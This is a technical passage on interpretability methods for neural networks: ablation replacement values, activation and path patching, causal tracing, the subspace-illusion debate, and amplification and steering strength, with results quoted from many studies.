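Li and Janson tested attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, where the network reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component in this task, about nine tenths of the apparent importance under zeroing was due to spoofing.

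They also compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which replaced a component's activity with its activity on the same sentence with different names. Across components, the rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zeroing. Zeroing would therefore rank the components in a noticeably different order from counterfactual ablation.

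There is no formula for a*, so the experimenter has to train it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the unit's mean and runs up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent, stopping early if the loss on separate examples no longer improves. Every set of units and every task needs its own search. The method also gives a deliberately low estimate of the unit's contribution. If every prompt in the task ends with a name, the best constant may push the network toward names, and the test will then miss any contribution the unit makes to that. Li and Janson note that the method doesn't completely remove spoofing, since any constant may still convey information to later layers.

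### When the choice changes the result

An informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B shows that zero and mean ablation can give very different results. The experimenter had found an SAE feature that responds to repeated words and wanted to know which attention head in the same layer drives it. Zeroing head 3 cut the feature's activity by 57%, far more than zeroing any other head. Setting head 3 to its mean output raised the activity by 7%. Head 2 had the largest effect under mean ablation, a rise of 14%, although zeroing it had made almost no difference. Head 3 may supply a constant that the feature needs to pass its threshold, without carrying information about whether a word is repeated. The experiment covered only one feature in one layer, but someone who had used only zero ablation would have concluded that head 3 drives the feature.

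Results depend more on the ablation method when experimenters reverse the test, keeping the candidates and ablating everything else to see whether the candidates are sufficient. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ran both tests on a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. Removing the chosen components changed the predicted token in 81% of cases with zero ablation, 74% with mean ablation and 75% with resampling. Keeping only those components preserved the prediction in 33% of cases when the rest were set to zero, 5% when they were set to their means and 3% when they were resampled. Zero ablation makes the candidates look more sufficient here because many of the other components lower the predicted token's score. Zeroing them removes that effect, so a small contribution from the candidates can be enough to preserve the prediction.

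*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar case. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a comparison set of heads labeled "near-zero" retained 69.9% of the model's accuracy when all other heads were zeroed, but zeroing that set lowered accuracy by only 5.6%. The accuracy that remains after zeroing all other units is therefore poor evidence that the units kept are sufficient.

In several comparisons of ordinary ablations, the choice of replacement changed the size of an effect more than its direction. Han and colleagues repeated their test of language and reasoning neurons in Qwen2.5-32B with three replacements. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks from the same domain.

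| Neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

In every row and with every method, performance fell less on tasks from other domains than on tasks from the target domain, so the dissociation holds. But the drop in the target domain is up to eight times as large with counterfactual values as with the other methods. Counterfactual values push the network toward the wrong answer, while the other methods only remove support for the right one. Han and colleagues also selected the neurons by estimating the effect of counterfactual replacement, which gives that method a further advantage.

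Li and Subramani found even closer agreement across five models and six tasks. When they removed sets of attention heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. For individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they ranked the neurons. Mean ablation made the neuron sets look somewhat more specific to their tasks. Under one ranking, removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 36.1 points more than removing another task's neurons with mean ablation, and by 29.4 points more with zero ablation. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered performance on mathematical word problems by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP block was the most important component for factual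 recall in GPT-2 small under both methods.

The size of the constant probably explains much of this pattern. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the two methods on units for grammar. The resulting losses correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models whose mean activity was close to zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, where mean activity was often well away from zero. However, they appear to have used a single mean pooled over all units and layers. Large means in individual units can cancel out in such a pool, so the near-perfect agreement in the five models may be partly an artifact.

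Halving the activity of units can give a different result from zeroing it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that zeroing 5 to 10 attention heads in Qwen3-8B, with the model's step-by-step reasoning mode off, raised its score on a mathematics competition from 30.0% to 36.6%, while halving their activity lowered it to 20.0%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the model solved two more in the first case and three fewer in the second, and these differences could be due to chance.

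### Choosing a value and a place to apply it

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that the choice of replacement value partly defines which task is being tested. They used a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew exactly, because a compiler had generated its weights. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One attention head needs each token's position to do this, and the positions are the same for every input. Resampling therefore leaves that information intact and makes the connection that supplies it appear unnecessary, while zeroing destroys the information and makes the connection appear necessary. Both results are correct, and the experimenter has to decide whether working out positions is part of the task.

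Zeroing is therefore suited to testing whether a network needs a unit for anything at all, including what the unit supplies on every input. It also suits practical questions, such as whether one can delete the unit to save computation. Mean or resample ablation is better for testing whether the network uses the unit's information about a concept. Optimal ablation suits tests of how important that information is, because it does the most to exclude spoofing. Testing a claim about a particular value, such as singular as opposed to plural, requires activation patching.

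For mean ablation, the dataset used to compute the average matters as much as the method. Suppose a unit's activation is 5 on all French text and 0 on English text. If the experimenter averages over French sentences and tests on French sentences, the activation stays at 5 and the ablation does nothing. Averaging over equal numbers of French and English sentences sets the activation to 2.5 for both languages, which removes the difference between them. The average should therefore include inputs without the concept. It should also include enough inputs overall, since Miller and colleagues found that the score of a well-known set of GPT-2 components rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts.

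The experimenter also has to decide at which token positions to ablate a unit. In "The keys to the cabinet", information about number first appears at "keys", and attention has to carry it to "cabinet", where the network predicts the verb. Ablating a unit only at the last token tests whether it matters when the verb is predicted, while ablating it at every position also tests whether it matters for reading the subject. The localizer AlKhamissi and colleagues used recorded only the last token, so it provides evidence about that position alone. For mean ablation, Li and Subramani computed a separate mean for each position i, averaging over all inputs at least i tokens long, so a unit that is always more active at the start of a prompt keeps that pattern when ablated.

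The choice of layer matters most for directions and coordinates of the residual stream, because later layers can write back what was removed. If the experimenter removes a direction only after layer 10, layer 11 can restore it, so the experiment tests whether the network depends on the direction at that point. To test whether the network depends on it at all, the experimenter removes it after every layer. A neuron or an attention head belongs to one layer, but ablating it may change which tokens later heads attend to, and backup units may compensate for the loss. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a way to prevent the change in attention. The experimenter records the attention weights of every head in the intact network and imposes them during the ablated run. In that study the results were similar with and without this step.

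To ablate an attention head, the experimenter also has to zero its output before the layer mixes it with the outputs of the other heads. The layer joins these outputs into one long vector, then mixes them by multiplying the vector by a matrix. Zeroing a head's slice of the vector before this multiplication removes that head, while zeroing a slice of the same size afterward removes a mixture of all the heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims*, found existing code that zeroes the slice after the multiplication, and compared the two methods on a copying task in GPT-2 small. Across 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. To check an ablation, the experimenter can confirm that the input to the matrix has changed only in the chosen head's slice.

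Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared zero, mean and resample ablation with their own method in language and vision transformers, and found that the ranking depended on the model and the setting. Experimenters should therefore report at least two kinds of ablation, normally zero and mean, with the same units, positions and test inputs. If both do similar damage, the cause is unlikely to be the loss of the units' average activity. If only zeroing does damage, the network may depend on that average, or zero may be an unnatural value that disrupts the network. Neither explanation shows that it uses the units' information about the concept. If only mean ablation does damage, the units may normally be inactive, which would make the mean the unnatural value.

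## Activation patching: swapping in activity from another input

Ablation tests whether a network depends on a unit's information, but reveals little about what that information is. Activation patching replaces the unit's activity with its activity on a second input that differs from the first only in the concept being tested. If the output then changes as it would if the concept had changed in the first input, the unit probably carries the concept's value.

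### The procedure

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a way to find which parts of a model recall that the Colosseum is in Rome. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activity. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace one unit's activity with its value from the first run. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the unit carries information about the landmark or its location. The experimenter repeats this for every unit of interest.

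The second prompt determines what the test can find. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates units that represent the language. To find units that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model retrieves, the experimenter can patch between a prompt about its city and one about its country. The test misses units that behave the same way on both prompts, because patching them changes nothing. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" would miss units that prepare the model to name a country.

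The two prompts normally need the same number of tokens, because each saved value has to go into the matching position. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from damaged inputs, therefore excluded corruptions that change the token count and patched only prompts with replaced or misspelled words.

### Restoring a behavior and breaking it

Researchers call the prompt that produces the behavior the clean prompt and the other the corrupted prompt. Copying clean activity into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether the unit is sufficient to restore the behavior. Copying corrupted activity into a clean run (noising) tests whether the unit is necessary to maintain it. Noising is the same operation as counterfactual ablation.

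The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose a unit C drives the behavior and depends on two earlier units, A and B.

| C is active when | Clean A copied into a corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are both active | No effect, because B is still corrupted | Breaks the behavior |
| A or B is active | Restores the behavior | No effect, because B is still clean |

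A null result in one patching direction is weak evidence that a unit is irrelevant. For example, noising tends to underestimate the importance of units that have backups, because the backups can compensate when those units are disrupted.

Sufficiency also has a narrow meaning here, because patching a component can restore a behavior that the component only partly computes. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Copying the neuron's activity from this run into a corrupted run on random words restores "Prize", because that activity already reflects the earlier computation. Copying only the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. An experimenter who only patched clean activity into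 corrupted runs would therefore miss the head. In the extreme case, copying the entire residual stream at the last position after the last layer always restores the behavior, but this doesn't show where the network computed it.

### Scoring the result

To compare units and prompts, experimenters usually normalize the effect:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted prompt and 2.0 after patching, the score is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75, meaning the patch has restored three quarters of the difference. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a negative score means it moved the output further from the clean result. For noising, the numerator becomes clean − patched, so a score of 1 means the patch has removed the whole difference. Scores are unreliable when the clean and corrupted results are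 close together, because the denominator is then small.

The score also depends on the measure. If only two words were possible in the example above, a logit difference of D would give the right word a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−D)). Another measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the clean run, the sum over all tokens of p_clean × ln(p_clean / p). It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

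| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Probability of the right word | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0 | 1.07 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Right word preferred (1 = yes) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most when the results differ. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so its contribution to the logits is roughly additive. But raising a logit by 2 can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

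Measuring a patch's effect by the probability of the right answer can also miss units that work against that answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for attention heads of this kind in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, where the model has to end a sentence about two people with the name that appears only once. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which for harmful heads meant an effect below −0.027. But the right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. One known harmful head scored −0.022 and was missed, but they detected it when they used the logit difference, which has no such floor.

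The logit difference can also mislead. A corrupted model usually favors the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model and evens out its predictions will raise the score. Checking the two logits separately reveals this. KL divergence covers the whole output, so it is useful when the behavior isn't a choice between two words, but it also registers changes unrelated to the concept.

### Causal tracing and the choice of corrupted prompt

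In 2022, Meng and colleagues used patching to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, such as those of "The Eiffel Tower", and then restored clean activity one location at a time. They called this causal tracing. The largest effects came from MLPs in the early-middle layers at the subject's last token, so they proposed that the model retrieves facts there. Finding such a location does not establish where an edit to the fact will succeed.

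Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of prompts, but instead of adding noise, they swapped the subject for a similar one with the same number of tokens, such as "The Colosseum". The clear peak near layer 16 almost disappeared. Noise produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping did, depending on how many layers they patched at once. Meng and colleagues had also patched several adjacent layers together, and Zhang and Nanda found that this amplified the peak, which was weak when they patched single layers. Under the original noise and probability measure, patching 3, 5 or 10 layers together had 1.4 to 1.75 times the effect of patching each separately and adding the results.

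These results weaken the evidence that recall is concentrated in a few layers, but don't show that the noise results are wrong. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping produced the sharper peak. The best evidence against using noise comes from the heads that copy the right name in indirect object identification. On clean prompts, these "name mover" heads gave 58% of their attention to the right name. After a swap they behaved the same way with the names reversed, but after noise they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the earlier heads that direct the name movers, they fully recovered the logit difference after a swap (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. They recommend swapping wherever a matching prompt exists.

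The results also depend on which words are corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the repeated name in the second clause, patching detected at most one of the three name movers, but almost every method found all three when they corrupted the two names in the first clause. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using narrow changes to explore a network, and broad changes that vary every part of the hypothesis to confirm a result.

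### Following one connection

Patching a unit affects everything downstream of it, so it doesn't reveal the route. Suppose patching head A changes the output. A may act only through a later neuron B, or it may write to the output directly while B boosts the signal. Path patching separates these cases by letting the change reach only one receiver. Because the residual stream is a sum, the experimenter can give B the input

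original stream − A's original output + A's output on the other prompt

while every other component receives the original stream. To test the direct route, they make the same substitution only in the stream that produces the output. If this changes nothing, A acts through other components.

In the "Nobel Peace" example, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize". This shows that the neuron depends directly on "Peace", which patching whole components would not show. Zhang and Nanda found that ordinary patching missed several heads that earlier researchers had identified with path patching. Zhang and Nanda concluded that finding the full set of heads required both path patching and manual inspection.

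### Estimating many patches at once

Exact patching needs a separate run for every unit, or 131,072 runs per pair of prompts for the residual-stream coordinates of Llama 3 8B. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (gradient of Y at the clean activity) × (patched activity − clean activity)

This is the gradient × activation ranking with the other prompt's value in place of zero. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied it to pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", where Y was the log probability of a plural verb minus that of a singular verb.

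As with gradient × activation, the estimate fails when the response is not linear. Suppose a neuron's activity a is 4 on the first prompt and 6 on the second, and a later neuron computes max(0, a − 5). The gradient through the later neuron is zero at a = 4, so the estimated change is zero, but moving a to 6 raises the later neuron's output by 1. Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate for most SAE features but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients were more accurate.

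They then kept only the highest-ranked units and set the rest to their means, leaving the early part of the network intact. About 100 units from an SAE decomposition preserved most of the small model Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to preserve half. The comparison favors the SAE, because some of its units are reconstruction errors, each of which is a whole vector.

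### Testing how the network uses a concept

Patching can also test a hypothesis about the steps of a computation. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and an experimenter thinks that it first adds two of them and then adds the third. They run it on 1 + 2 + 3 and overwrite some units with their activity from 4 + 5 + 6. The new output depends on what the units carry:

| What the units carry | Predicted output |
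|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| The second number | 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 |
| The final answer | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

Ablation would probably produce a wrong answer in each of the first three cases, so it would show that the units matter but not how the network uses them.

Causal abstraction is the formal version of this comparison. The experimenter writes the hypothesis as an algorithm with variables, assigns each variable to a part of the network, and makes the same swap, called an interchange intervention, in both the algorithm and the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) expresses ordinary activation patching, path patching and ablation in this framework. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. An accuracy of 100% supports the algorithm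 only for the swaps tested, and another algorithm may predict the same outputs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that an intervention can show that changing some activity causes a behavior under the tested conditions, but not that the activity is the only mechanism or that the result extends to new kinds of prompt.

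A variable may lie along a direction and not in separate units. To swap it, the experimenter replaces only the activity along a vector d of length 1:

h′ = h + (h_source·d − h·d)d

Here h is the activity on the current input and h_source is the activity on the other input. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains d to make the patched outputs match the algorithm's predictions, without changing the network's weights.

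### The subspace illusion

A direction found this way can have the predicted effect even if the network doesn't normally use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with activity (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 × the first + 2 × the second + 1 × the third. The network uses only the third unit. The first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

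If the input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit, which the network actually uses, gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. The direction d = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected first unit with the dormant second unit. The two states differ by 4/√2 along d, so patching along d adds (2, 2, 0). The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch gives the same output as patching the third unit because the first unit differs between the inputs and the second can change the output.

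Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. In indirect object identification, the network tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. They patched between sentences that differed only in this order and measured how much of the right name's lead in score over the wrong name was lost. A loss above 100% means that the wrong name scored higher on average.

| Patch, at the last token of layer 8 | Loss of logit difference | Answers flipped |
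|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that name movers don't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP's activity slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but replacing its activity along one direction removed almost half of that preference. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the direction's disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test, so they recommend searching there. MLPs have many disconnected directions. This one has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity can't affect its output. They also found an effective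 direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that a patch can succeed even if the MLP hasn't learned the concept.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects genuine directions. They apply it to the third unit of the three-unit network, d = (0, 0, 1). Part of this direction is also disconnected, because a change of (0, −1, 2) leaves the output the same. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, one fifth of the full effect.

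However, that result comes from using a vector shorter than 1 in a formula that requires length 1. Wu, Geiger and colleagues note that the original test rescales the vector, and write that this makes the loss even larger. But rescaling it to (0, 2, 1)/√5 gives a new state of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of exactly 5, so the genuine direction passes. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because removing its disconnected part and rescaling leaves the same vector. The test can't separate the two directions in such a small network, so the case for the illusion depends on the results from GPT-2.

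Wu, Geiger and colleagues also dispute those results. The learned MLP direction flipped at most 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything, since DAS has reached about 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually share a signal, so a component is important if patching it alone removes almost half of the preference, even if this rarely flips the answer. The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "illusion", because Wu, Geiger and colleagues treat these directions as facts about the network's geometry that a good method should discover. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both their reply and the conference version of the paper by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

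### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a general account of such results. They prove that when an experimenter splits a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, approximately, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. In the three-unit network, which is linear, the sum is exact:

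| Direction patched | Change in output |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | +4 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | −4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | +4 |
| Whole state | +4 |

The first two directions cancel whenever the network runs normally. Makelov and colleagues accept that one could describe the MLP in GPT-2 as containing two real signals that cancel in this way. They consider this unlikely, because almost every MLP between two communicating components would then need such a pair.

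Patching a learned direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole state. On CausalGym, a benchmark of methods for locating concepts, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the training objective. The usual objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so training selects directions whose effect the rest of the state normally opposes. They retrained DAS to match the effect of replacing the entire input, and in 14 models the learned direction's effect in the state just before the output came close to that target.

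Papers should therefore report the effect of patching the whole state alongside any learned result for comparison. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine has a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole state. A high score from a learned direction is poor evidence that the direction isolates the concept better than the full state does.

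### States the network never produces

Patching combines natural activity from two inputs, but the result can be an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this is almost unavoidable when patching single coordinates. Suppose the natural states for a concept fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is √2 from the center. With enough pairs, patching will produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural states in practice with three common methods, including DAS.

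Some of these states are harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. Others produce the expected behavior by an unexpected route. In one of their examples, a small network assigns inputs to class A when any of its three hidden units is active. One hidden unit computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero on every natural input. Typical values of (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) are (1, 0, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0) for class B. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which changes the B state to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit's output rises to 0.5 and the network classifies the input as A, while the other two hidden units, which normally detect class A, stay at zero. The intervention therefore appears to confirm the hypothesis, even though it works through a unit that is never active on natural inputs.

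The same patch can also behave differently in another context. Grant and colleagues added a context signal to the network, and when that signal fell within a certain range, the patched state produced a third class, C. They recommend reporting how far patched states lie from natural ones and repeating the test in several contexts. They also trained DAS with a penalty that pulls each patched state toward the average of natural states with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the patched states more natural without reducing accuracy. But a state close to the natural ones can still activate a hidden route.

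*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, recommends patching activity unrelated to the concept as a control. If unrelated patches of similar size change the output as much as the original patch, the effect probably comes from disturbing the network rather than from the concept.

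## Amplification: turning the units up

Amplification tests whether the candidate units are sufficient to produce the concept, often on an input unrelated to it. The result depends on how, and how much, the experimenter raises the units' activity.

### Gains, fixed values and additions

An experimenter can multiply a unit's activity by a factor (a gain), fix it at a chosen value, or add a constant to it.

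| Method | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Gain of 3 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Fixed at 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Addition of 6 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Multiplying a silent unit's activity by a gain has no effect, because three times zero is zero. A gain can therefore strengthen a concept already present in the input but can't introduce a missing one. For example, if a neuron fires only on French text, you can't test whether it can make the model switch to French by multiplying its activity on English text. Setting the activity to a fixed value or adding to it works on any input. A gain also keeps the sign of the activity, which can be negative in many recent models, so a gain of 3 turns −1 into −3.

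Fixing a unit's activity at one value removes all differences in that activity between inputs, while adding a constant preserves them. The most natural fixed value is the unit's average activity on inputs that contain the concept. Higher values may put the network in a state it never normally reaches. In such a state, it can produce the expected behavior through a mechanism it doesn't otherwise use, as Grant and colleagues showed for patching.

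The same methods apply to directions. Adding a direction d to the residual stream h gives

h′ = h + αd

where α sets the strength. This is the usual way to steer a model. Raising a neuron's activity by 6 is a special case, because it adds 6 times the neuron's fixed output vector to the stream. For a d of length 1, a gain g on the direction is

h′ = h + (g − 1)(h·d)d

With g = 0, this becomes the formula for ablating a direction. If h has no component along d, h·d is zero and the gain again has no effect.

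### What amplification adds to ablation

Ablation and amplification can give four combinations of results.

| | Amplification produces the concept | Amplification does not produce it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ablation removes the behavior** | The units are necessary and sufficient under the conditions tested | The units may need other units that the input leaves inactive, or the strength was wrong |
| **Ablation leaves the behavior intact** | Other units can do the same job, or the network doesn't normally use this route | No evidence of a causal role, though the test may have reached too few units |

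Keeping only the candidates and ablating everything else, as Oskin did, tests sufficiency in a different sense. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines a community of nine neurons for the plural ending "-s". The experimenters kept only those neurons and a set of "always on" neurons, measured how far the prediction moved from the intact network's, and repeated this for every subset of the nine. Because the inputs call for a plural, this test shows whether the nine neurons can complete a computation that the input has already started, whereas amplification on a neutral input shows whether they can start it.

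### Improving a task is harder than damaging it

If a set of units supports a task, zeroing them should lower performance and amplifying them should raise it. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, tested both predictions on four kinds of multiple-choice question: classifying names, dividing sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron raises the probability of the right option relative to the three wrong ones. For each task, they called the 100 neurons with the most positive scores "good" and the 100 with the most negative scores "bad". Then they set the neurons to zero or doubled their activity. The table gives the change in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy, averaged over the four tasks.

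| Intervention | Llama 2 7B | Baichuan 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good neurons zeroed | −42.1% | −46.0% | −22.8% |
| Bad neurons doubled | −44.6% | −28.9% | −26.0% |
| Good neurons doubled | +14.3% | +19.3% | +7.9% |
| Bad neurons zeroed | +10.8% | +19.3% | +3.7% |

Doubling the good neurons improved performance much less than zeroing them reduced it. But in both Llama models, doubling the bad neurons did about as much damage as zeroing the good ones. So amplification isn't a weaker intervention than ablation. With either method, it is easier to damage performance than to improve it.

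A ceiling on accuracy explains little of the difference between the harm and the gain. Llama 2 7B originally classified 60% of names correctly, and guessing among four options would give 25%. The most harmful combination of neurons lowered its accuracy by 32 of the 35 points above chance, while the most helpful combination raised it by only 15 of the 40 points available. A more likely reason is that a right answer depends on many parts of the network. Disabling one part can be enough to spoil the answer, but strengthening one doesn't make up for weakness in another. Units with a large causal role may therefore produce only a small gain when amplified.

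The two interventions also affected other tasks differently. After Li and colleagues excluded neurons that several tasks shared, weakening one task's neurons mainly hurt that task, but strengthening them sometimes improved other tasks. They suggest, as an intuition they did not test, that some abilities have a threshold. Suppose an ability helps with task Y only when its strength is at least 1, and its strength is currently 0.8. Zeroing the neurons behind that ability doesn't affect Y, because the ability wasn't helping with it. Doubling them raises the strength to 1.6, and Y improves.

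Strengthening neurons can hurt other tasks too. In Llama 2 7B, the sentiment neurons were strengthened by doubling the good ones and zeroing the bad ones. This raised accuracy on sentiment by 10.7% and lowered it on commonsense questions by 11.8%. Doing the same with the commonsense neurons raised commonsense accuracy by 10.7% and lowered sentiment accuracy by 18.3%. An experimenter who has shown that ablating neurons affects only the target task still has to test whether amplifying them does too.

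Amplification may also raise the probability of the right answer only because it raises that of every answer option. Li and colleagues compared their neurons with those from an earlier method, which ranked neurons using the probability of the right option without comparing it to the wrong ones. On 300 questions about names, amplifying the earlier method's neurons increased the probability of the right option by 139% on average, but also increased that of the wrong options by 106%, so those neurons may partly promote answer letters in general. Amplifying Li and colleagues' good neurons increased the probability of the right option by 155% and reduced that of the wrong options by 23%. Comparing right and wrong answers, for example with the logit difference, reveals this problem.

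Zeroing the components that suppress a concept amplifies it without requiring a choice of scaling factor. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, do this with image generators. They estimate each parameter's contribution to a concept by multiplying its value by its gradient, then set the parameters with the most negative contributions to zero, which makes the concept more likely to appear. They note that choosing how much to scale a component is not trivial, but their method still requires choosing how many parameters to zero.

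### Setting the strength

Wu and colleagues found that both the size and the apparent meaning of steering's effect depended on how strongly they steered the model. They used 24 concepts in matched pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo. To find the direction for Paris, they averaged the residual stream over a few sentences about the city and subtracted the average over ten neutral sentences. They added this direction while the model read six neutral prompts, such as one beginning "My favourite". They then measured how much the log probability of Paris words (Paris, France, Eiffel, French) rose relative to that of Tokyo words. A concept passed if its own direction raised this difference, the other concept's direction reversed it, and random directions had no such effect.

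Researchers usually report strength as the raw coefficient α. In five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the same raw coefficient added a vector that was between 0.12 and 0.27 times as long as the stream, with no clear relation to model size. Because the network rescales the stream before each layer reads it, the length of the added vector matters mainly in proportion to the length of the stream. One model was therefore receiving more than twice the dose of another. Wu and colleagues instead set

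h′ = h + c‖h‖d̂

where ‖h‖ is the length of the stream, d̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, and c is the chosen strength. If the stream has a length of 200 and c is 0.2, the added vector has a length of 40.

With this scale, the effect rose with c, peaked at low to intermediate strengths, and then fell. The peak came at a different c in each model. Geometry explains part of the fall. If d̂ is perpendicular to the stream, adding it makes the stream √(1 + c²) times as long. Rescaling then shrinks everything the stream already contained to 1/√(1 + c²) of its former strength. That is 98% at c = 0.2, 71% at c = 1 and 24% at c = 4, by which point the model has lost most of its information about the prompt.

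Generated text can collapse at much lower strengths. At c = 0.2, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the fluent story about Paris mentioned earlier, but at c = 0.35 it repeated "Parisian" over and over. The rest of the stream still had 94% of its strength, so crowding out can't be the main cause. More likely, each "Parisian" in the text made the next one more probable. The lowest strength above zero in the probability test was 0.25, so most of that curve covers strengths at which this story would probably have collapsed. An experimenter who chooses c from the probabilities of a few words should check it on generated text.

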